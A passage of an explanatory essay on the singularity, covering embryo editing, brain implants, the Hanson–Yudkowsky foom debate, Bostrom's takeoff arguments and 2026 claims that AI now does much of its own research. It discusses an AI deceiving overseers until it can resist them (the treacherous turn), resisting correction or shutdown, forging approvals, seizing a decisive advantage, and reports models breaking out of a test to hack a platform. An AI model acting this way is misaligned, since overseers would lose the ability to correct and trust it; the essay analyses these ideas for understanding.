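Editing an embryo's DNA doesn't require a large number of embryos, and could in principle add variants that neither parent has. It is much better suited to a disease caused by one faulty gene than to intelligence. Each variant linked to intelligence has a tiny effect, so an editor would have to change hundreds of them safely. The editor would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can predict intelligence from variants that merely tend to be inherited along with the causal ones, but changing those variants would do nothing.

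The only people known to have been born after embryo editing are three children in China. He Jiankui announced the first two, twin girls, in 2018. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, but the edits did not match the natural variant he meant to copy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The United States and Britain are among the many countries that restrict heritable editing. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it, and British law forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo. In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year, however, a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors for research on editing embryos to prevent disease. It said it would not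 try to create a baby until the method was safe.

### What implants could do by 2026

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, puts thin threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. A computer learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements and uses them to move a cursor. Its trial participants are paralysed or have lost their speech. Fortune (2025) reported the third patient in January 2025 and noted that such procedures usually require surgeons to open the skull.

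A year later, 21 people had Neuralink implants, according to the company's own figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms that seven of the operations took place at a London hospital between October and December 2025. The number of users has grown quickly from a low base, but more slowly than Neuralink once planned. *Neuralink statistics*, a tally by the fan site ElonX, lists 19 users at the end of 2025, compared with the 38 planned in the company's 2023 presentation to investors. Musk has promised "high-volume" production, but the head of a rival firm told The Debrief that this might realistically mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands.

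The benefits to patients are large. Tesla North reports that one man, Nick, controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second within a week, and used a robotic arm to feed himself. Other participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink next aims to reach 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation. University researchers have had comparable success with different hardware. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, enabled a man with motor neurone disease to speak through a computer that got about 97% of his words right.

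But someone using an ordinary mouse manages 8 to 10 bits per second, so the best participants have only matched or slightly passed what a healthy hand does. Their rate is also far below the million bits per second that Vinge imagined for a link through the optic nerve. The implant is an excellent treatment, but a healthy person who had brain surgery in 2026 to control a computer would gain almost nothing.

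### Musk's proposal to merge with AI

Musk wants implants to connect people to AI as well as treat paralysis. He argued in 2017 that people risk becoming irrelevant beside AI unless they merge with it, and that the main obstacle is the speed of the connection. He said that computers exchange data at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019 he said that AI would leave people behind even if it were benign, but that a fast enough interface could let them "go along for the ride".

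The argument for a faster link between brain and computer assumes that people think faster than they can type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated how much information people express in tasks such as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, and consistently found rates of around 10 bits per second. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the next letter is easy to guess. On the same basis, Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute would be about 12 bits per second. If the brain decides what to say at this rate, a faster connection would add little, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead.

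Musk's defenders can reply that this measures deliberate output. The eyes take in millions of times more information than a person can report, and much of the brain's processing is unconscious. An implant might draw on that, for instance by sending a computer the half-formed picture in an architect's mind. Researchers have already reconstructed rough images from brain activity, so the idea isn't absurd. But although the computer would receive richer information, the brain would reach decisions no faster than before.

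Alternatively, the added computer could do the thinking, as Kurzweil expects. The combined system might then be as fast as any AI, but removing the human part would make little difference. Suppose a company run by AI competes with one in which every decision has to pass through a person's brain. The second company will be slower, and its owners will be tempted to consult the person less and less. A merger could keep a person informed and comfortable, but it would not give that person control.

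### Why the human loop is slow

Enhancement can run away only if enhanced people make better enhancements and each generation does so quickly enough. Embryo selection is slow. Someone chosen as an embryo in 2027 will be about 25 before she can contribute much to genetics, so the first improvement in the method that depends on her intelligence might arrive in the early 2050s. AI developers can train and release a new model in months. If a cycle took six months, they would complete about fifty in those 25 years.

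Repeated selection in the laboratory doesn't remove this delay. Ten rounds might take only a few years, but they would all depend on what ordinary scientists already knew. The feedback would start only when the children grew up and could do research themselves. If they were as clever as the upper bounds suggest, they might be ready in 15 years instead of 25, and they might then discover a faster method than breeding. So a biological intelligence explosion isn't impossible, but its first cycle would take most of a human childhood, which would give people time to notice the children and argue about them.

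Implants and drugs would work on adults, which makes them better candidates than embryo selection for a fast loop of self-improvement. Engineers can update an implant's software overnight, but changing the electrodes requires another operation, and each new design has to go through trials. No implant has yet made a healthy person better at designing implants, which would be the first step in such a loop.

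Short delays would not be enough if the easy gains ran out, as Hanson expected. One of his examples in the 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity* was education. Learning how to learn ought to speed students up, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and eventually another year of study adds little. The economist Bryan Caplan observed on Econlib (2013) that people with high IQs who devote their careers to studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter.

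Caplan's observation is weaker than it looks, since those researchers had no way to change their brains. Hanson's point applies directly to embryo selection, where diminishing returns are part of the formula. Unlike engineering, selection is also limited to recombining genetic variants that people already have.

Bottlenecks would also limit what more brilliant scientists could add to the economy. Hanson gave the example of electricity in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* Even if it cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for the wires, which he thought made up most of the price.

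Modest enhancement could still matter through its effect on AI. A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the proportion of people with exceptionally high scores. About 1.35 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ were 3.7 points higher, that figure would more than double, to about 2.95. Some of the extra people would become AI researchers, and the machines they built could then improve faster than humans can, so human enhancement would only have to start the process.

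The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every child is selected. If one child in ten were, the number above 145 would rise by only about 12%, and those children would join the profession around 2050. They would make little difference if other people had already built greater-than-human AI. If AI had stalled, a 12% increase in the most gifted researchers might be less useful than hiring more of the existing ones. They might also work on making AI safe, so speeding up research this way wouldn't necessarily raise the risk. Repeated selection, if it worked, would change these numbers greatly, so it deserves more attention than the tests now on sale.

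### Harms without a singularity

These technologies can harm parents and patients even if they never lead to runaway change. Some companies already sell embryo scores for intelligence. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the research, notes that professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinics. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects its use to grow anyway because parents want desirable traits. Ishii worries about false expectations, parents treating children as products, and stigma for people who lack the favoured traits. He recommends that governments consider a ban, possibly with later exceptions for serious adult-onset diseases.

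A national ban on screening embryos for intelligence is hard to enforce because patients can send genetic data abroad. British law lets clinics screen embryos only to avoid serious disease, according to Progress Educational Trust. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients had asked their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight, an American company that ranks embryos for traits including IQ and charges up to $50,000.

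At that price the customers are rich, which raises the worry about a genetic upper class. An average advantage of 3 or 4 points is small compared with the advantage the same parents can buy through schooling, so for now the inequality comes more from money than from genes. Genetic inequality would become serious if the gains reached 20 or 30 points while the price stayed high, though even gains that large would be far from superhuman intelligence.

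Coercion could begin with similarly modest technology. Parents may feel they have to select embryos once their neighbours do, and an employer or an army could make an implant a condition of a job. A person with an implant also depends on the company that maintains it. Second Sight, an American firm, sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people some vision. When it ran short of money, it stopped supporting the devices, leaving its customers with obsolete implants.

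Doctors already know the medical risks. Collecting eggs can make a woman ill, and brain surgery can cause bleeding or infection. Within weeks of the first Neuralink operation, most of the electrode threads had pulled out of the patient's brain tissue, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control of the cursor. He had agreed to take that risk, but a child born from an edited embryo cannot consent and can pass any mistake on to her own children.

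## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and the shift from enhancement to AI takeoff

Enhancing people is slower than improving software, because children take decades to grow up and every new implant has to go through trials. From about 2000, some of the people who had been discussing drugs, implants and machine minds together began to concentrate on machine minds. Bostrom, the most influential of them, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, a detailed account of how people could lose control of AI.

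### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon decided that such an AI would be extremely dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and the institute took up that problem instead. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil, Drexler, More, Bostrom and Bill McKibben all spoke at the first one, so enhancement and AI were still part of the same argument.

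By 2011 the Singularity Institute's name had become a nuisance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) records Yudkowsky telling an audience that a better name would have been the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He still thought that people with brain-computer interfaces could start such an explosion, but that an AI rewriting its own code would probably be the purest and fastest form. His argument also didn't depend on Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating technological change. Some of the institute's leading supporters thought there had been no acceleration at all, and Yudkowsky pointed out that any steady progress would eventually produce AI. The institute gave up the name and the summits, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

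### One leap or gains spread across an economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who then shared a blog, debated whether a single AI could go from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined, which they called "foom". Hanson also expected rapid change, and thought the world economy might eventually double every month or so. But he doubted that one project would capture most of the gains.

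Hanson's main evidence was the history of earlier jumps in growth. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. The places that industrialized first gained an advantage, but they needed to trade with everyone else. Hanson thought the leaders' advantage had shrunk because information leaked more easily.

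Hanson also cited a test case from intelligence amplification. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

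Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. He argued that the same kind of brain had produced all of science and technology, whereas an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing. He thought modest enhancement through a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but that a self-improving AI would break the pattern altogether.

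His historical evidence was human evolution. Natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and he saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had taken exponentially longer. This is only one case, and it has another explanation. Humans owe much of their power to language and to knowledge that many people built up over generations, so the gap between us and chimpanzees may be due to shared knowledge, which would support Hanson's view.

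They also disagreed about how big the leap had to be. Hanson thought an AI could take over the world within a week only if its capability grew by twenty orders of magnitude, doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the leap took two years. Once the AI could strongly improve itself, he expected it to need another two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology. Six orders of magnitude in two years would still mean doubling about every five weeks.

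Neither man foresaw how engineers would build the leading AI systems. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights, working on "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Instead, companies spent billions of dollars training general learning programs on data, and Yudkowsky later admitted that this had worked faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Hanson was closer on how widely the gains would spread, since several companies have stayed close to the lead. But the debate was mainly about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, so the record up to that point can't settle it. Hanson considered a local explosion unlikely but worth having some people work on.

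### Bostrom's routes to superintelligence

Bostrom begins with the claim that people can make greater-than-human intelligence, the first of the five steps in the singularity argument. He considers several ways to do this: AI, computer simulation of a scanned brain, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He thinks genetic selection could eventually produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, and that these people might speed up work on AI.

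Bostrom expected machines to go further than biological brains because they lack some of biology's limits. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. The machine's advantage in speed is smaller than these figures suggest, because billions of neurons work at once and a single processor does only a few things at a time.

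Copying is a better argument for the second step, that greater intelligence can improve its successors. Training an engineer takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained program in minutes, and every copy has the original's skills. The first machine that could do good AI research would therefore soon become thousands of researchers.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He described its speed with a simple equation:

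rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and each improvement takes 10, the system gets ten improvements a year. Once the system contributes another 100 units a year, it gets twenty, but if each improvement has also become twice as hard, it still gets only ten.

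Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, explains that he expected effort to rise before then too, because success would attract money and companies could buy more hardware. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

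This is his case for the third step, that returns do not shrink too fast, and it depends on the same uncertain quantity as the growth equations. A critic in the reading group thought the case weak because a sudden surplus of either computers or text for a machine to learn from could give only a one-off boost, and developers had probably used up both surpluses already. Katja Grace, who led the group, also objected. She pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) that before crossover most of a system's improvement would come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world would be improving about as fast.

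Other critics objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. In 2014 Hanson wrote that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in a 2017 essay, describing intelligence as a space with many dimensions rather than a ladder. They have a point, because a machine can be brilliant at chess and useless at everything else. But Bostrom's argument requires machines to become very good at a handful of tasks, such as AI research, hacking, persuasion and planning, rather than to have one master ability. Chalmers left open whether skill at AI research would bring the others with it.

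El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. He noted that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the annual gain on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The spending shows that progress was expensive. The falling gains are weaker evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100% and systems near the top have little room to improve. His evidence also ends in 2025, and by 2026 AI companies were reporting that their systems did a substantial part of the work on new ones.

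### What the first system could do with a lead

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. This possibility supports the fourth step, the loss of control, but depends heavily on how fast takeoff happens. A project that is a month ahead can complete a three-day takeoff before its nearest rival begins, but the same lead matters very little if takeoff lasts thirty years, since rivals can copy the work, hire away the staff or call in their governments.

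In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained how large a jump in productivity a project would need to gain a decisive advantage. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still command fewer resources than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would account for only a modest share of the world's output. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property seized than to steal everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could still give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone.

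Another participant cited the conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions, as an example of a decisive advantage. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had help from disease and from local allies who wanted to overthrow their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, answered that an AI could find human allies too. He imagined it advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. The conquests make a takeover by a small force more plausible, but the Spaniards also came from a large society with ships, steel and centuries of experience at war. A new AI system would have to get most of its physical power from people who might notice what it was doing.

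### Goals and convergent subgoals

An AI with a decisive advantage would be harmless if its goals matched people's. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that nobody can count on this, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine could be excellent at planning even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

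Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them, but a being can know a moral truth without caring about it, as a con artist can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it. The stronger reply to Bostrom is that his orthogonality thesis implies that bad goals are possible, but not that they are likely, since developers don't choose goals at random.

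Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, fills part of this gap. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same subgoals. A machine built to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and if nobody switched it off or changed its goal. Even if it hated no one, such a machine would have a reason to resist correction, which supports the fourth step. It could also have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people need, which supports the fifth step, catastrophe.

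A machine might also behave well only until it was strong enough to resist human control. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a machine whose goal is to please its project's sponsor. It realises that it could please him most by turning him into a "grinning idiot". If people could still stop it, the machine might hide this idea until they no longer could. Bostrom calls this switch from good to bad behaviour a treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. Yet a machine must be able to reason about its overseers to deceive them in this way, so researchers can test for that ability and look for signs of hidden plans.

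Later philosophers doubted that convergence implies as much as Bostrom thought. Using decision theory, J. Dmitri Gallow found in 2024 that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance, and prefer options that gave it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that his results only weakly supported the prediction of catastrophe.

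One answer is that companies train AI systems for long and difficult projects, where money, computers and time usually help, rather than to have random desires. But companies also train systems to accept correction, which should weaken any tendency to seek power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats power-seeking as conditional on a system's objectives, its environment and the limits people place on it. This is easier to defend than the claim that every capable AI would seek power, but it requires examining each system individually.

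The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader objection in notes on a conversation with Yudkowsky, published as *3rd discussion*. He thought Yudkowsky's claims about self-improvement and goal-seeking each relied on one powerful abstraction that would become much messier in the real world, so there would probably be an intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare. Real systems have improved through many partial stages. A defender of the argument can accept this and still worry that people will waste the time, or that lessons from weaker systems won't apply to stronger ones.

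### From the singularity to the control problem

Bostrom mostly avoided the word "singularity", complaining of its "techno-utopian connotations". Vinge had been troubled by the difficulty of warning people about a future he called unknowable. Bostrom avoided this difficulty by arguing that most goals would give a superintelligence a reason to take resources and resist correction, which didn't require him to say what it would invent. Because his argument is more specific than Vinge's, more of it can turn out to be wrong.

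Enhancement became less important because a person with a brain implant starts with human motives, so the worry that a superintelligence could have almost any goal hardly applies to her. In *Superintelligence*, enhanced people matter mainly because they might change the timing of AI or help make it safe.

Bostrom devoted much of the book to the problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the book, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but adds that people have the advantage of making the first move. Bostrom considered confining the machine, limiting its abilities and giving it suitable goals. He thought people had to solve the control problem before the machine became too powerful to correct.

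The physicist Stephen Hawking brought a short version of this argument to a much larger audience. In May 2014, two months before the book came out, he and three other scientists wrote in the Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete.

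Hawking had no special expertise in AI, and his warning adds no evidence to Good's argument. He also didn't explain why machines would replace people just because people couldn't compete with them. Bostrom tried to fill that gap with his account of goals. Hawking thought biological change could speed up too. In essays published after his death in 2018, he predicted that some people would use genetic engineering to create superhumans, and that unimproved humans couldn't compete with them either.

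### Losing control without a fast takeoff

Fast takeoff is one way to lose control of AI, but people could also lose it slowly, through the kind of dependence Kaczynski described, even if the AI never improved after it was installed. Suppose a government uses AI to draft its budgets, then to choose between them, and finally dismisses the officials who did this work. Twenty years later, the system starts making choices that voters dislike. Nobody left in the ministry can run the budget without it, and neighbouring countries that use AI are richer. The government could still switch the system off, but it probably wouldn't, because doing so would cause too much harm.

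The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered dependence on machines a more serious danger than superintelligence. In a 2015 essay he called the singularity an urban legend and worried that people would hand authority to machines that don't understand what they are doing, while letting their own skills decay. He was right that this could happen without superintelligence, but it doesn't make Bostrom's worry less likely, and the two can reinforce each other. People who rely on an incompetent machine have a reason to take the work back when it makes mistakes, but they have no such reason if the machine does the job better than they can. By the time its goals matter, they may have no practical way to replace it.

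Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people can lose control of systems that don't surpass them in every field. They distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a disaster. Delegating decisions isn't enough to make it permanent, because people may keep the right and the ability to change the arrangement. It becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to reverse it.

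A slow takeoff is still safer than a fast one, because it gives people time to notice and repair failures and makes it harder for one project to get far ahead. But it also gives people more time to connect AI to banks, armies and power grids. The AI incidents of 2026, in which agents acted outside their developers' instructions, happened without a takeoff of the kind Bostrom described.

Keeping human approval in the process would help at any speed. In Luuk's simulation of purely digital work, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps had to wait for authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. But Vinge's prisoner would have tried to forge an approval or talk someone into giving one, which the simulated agent could not do.

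### Surveys of AI researchers

Most researchers asked about takeoff in several surveys have expected it to be slower than "foom", a sudden jump to superintelligence. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

A 2016 survey, sent to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, asked about the intelligence explosion more directly. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct:

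| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The question covered only the second and third steps, so someone could answer "quite likely" and still expect a very good outcome.

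In late 2023 a later wave of the survey drew responses from 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences. Among those asked about the feedback loop, a majority put the chance at about even or higher, compared with half in 2016. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. But the answers show that the argument had serious support among people who build AI, and that they remained divided over it.

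## The claim in 2026 that the singularity has begun

In July 2026 two of the best-known people in the AI industry announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast three days later. Unlike Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts, which nobody could test for decades, a claim about the present can be tested now. But neither man specified which of Yudkowsky's three meanings he had in mind (accelerating change, an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction), and each needs a different test.

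### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark

Altman had come close to this claim a year earlier, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge and Kurzweil had compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody can see into one. Altman, however, described the future in some detail. He expected AI systems to start having novel insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical tasks in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He called progress "one smooth curve" on which the singularity happens bit by bit, which describes accelerating change, despite his event horizon metaphor.

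The essay also contains a modest version of the intelligence explosion. Altman thought that existing AI tools would help researchers build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without human help. He also mentioned two slower loops, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots might one day run the mines and factories that make more robots.

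On the podcast, Altman left out the qualifications. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes include no definition. They also fit badly with his essay. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so if progress follows one smooth curve, the singularity has no starting moment. Altman could answer, as Kurzweil answered Kelly, that steady growth can cross a threshold in its effects on people's lives, but he would then have to name the threshold that AI crossed in the summer of 2026.

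In February 2025, Musk said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* His July 2026 post replied to someone else's list of recent advances, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The list included an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Events like these are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they don't show that it is improving itself at a growing rate.

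Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May 2026 he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. So he thought the singularity itself was still to come, almost a year after Altman had declared that we were past the event horizon.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to stating a test. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro asked whether an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. They call this recursive self-improvement, a term also used more loosely for a loop in which AI only assists. Their answer was "We are not there yet", though they thought it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In September, Clark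 joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in publishing a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Their collaboration shows that senior people at rival companies take Good's idea seriously, but not that they believe the explosion has started.

### The sceptics

In remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He's right, and this is the most damaging criticism anyone made of the declarations. He also tested the claim by pointing out that no age of abundance had arrived and that people could still switch the systems off. But abundance isn't part of any of the three meanings, and an intelligence explosion could begin while the off switch still worked. He doubted that any singularity would happen this decade, which needs more support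 than the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AI with general, human-like abilities had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two views are consistent if human-level AI need not lead to runaway change. If Huang is right that such AI has arrived, Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion looks weaker, because none occurred in the following months. But someone who believes in the explosion can reply that today's systems don't yet have the abilities Good had in mind.

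Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, rejected the comparison with human intelligence altogether. Like Kelly, they denied that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, and they added that we imagine a mind catching up with ours because the systems talk like us. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a singularity from a chatbot's fluency, but machines would only need to be good at AI research for an intelligence explosion to happen.

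Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in 2026, but thought that AI still couldn't keep learning on the job. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day. He also said that people might pass into the singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the event horizon. Bostrom used the horizon to mean a point of no return, whereas Vinge had used it to mean a limit on what we can see. If Bostrom is right, neither Altman nor Marcus can tell from daily experience whether we have crossed it.

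When Forbes asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell whether the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman", because Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* reports his remark and then describes a more useful disagreement. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer and investor, thinks Claude will design and write the next Claude, with people overseeing only the edges of the work, and concludes that the singularity has started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, accepts self-improvement as the test but denies that AI has passed it. Evidence of how much of the work Claude does could settle their disagreement.

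### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it set out a prototype index of how much of its research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

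- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

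This is a very fast change, but the index probably makes it look more abrupt than it was. A task counts as AI-led once a person can supervise it without directing each stage. If many tasks were just short of that threshold in February, a moderately better model could have pushed them all past it within months. The word "leads" also suggests more autonomy than the definition does, because people still choose the tasks.

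The figures also call for caution because Anthropic drew them from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. How the work is divided into tasks matters too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has pointed out that the job descriptions economists normally use are much too broad for tracking the automation of AI research.

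Anthropic's best-known experiment is easier to interpret. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

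The task stayed the same, so the comparison between models is fair, and Claude clearly became much better at this kind of work. But *When AI builds itself* warns in a footnote against reading 52 as the speed-up of real training. The result depends on how much waste the starting program contains, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the programs that train its large models.

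The gains shrink as the measure gets closer to the pace of research as a whole:

| What Anthropic measured or estimated | Increase | When |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrites it | about 52 times | April 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | second quarter of 2026 |
| Research staff's estimate of their output with AI, compared with none | about 4 times | March 2026 |
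| Pace of AI research with AI, compared with none | less than 2 times | August 2026 |

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added in May 2026, but the company says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. It also thinks its staff somewhat overestimated their own output. The eightfold figure comes from its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

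Bottlenecks explain much of the difference. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project, and the rest is spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% as long, a speedup of only about 1.6 times. At Anthropic, Claude already produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

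### Whether Claude can choose what to work on

A loop that runs without people would also need research judgement, the ability to choose good questions and recognize dead ends. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

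Those percentages are weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In the same test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, how to use a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to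 full-sized models.

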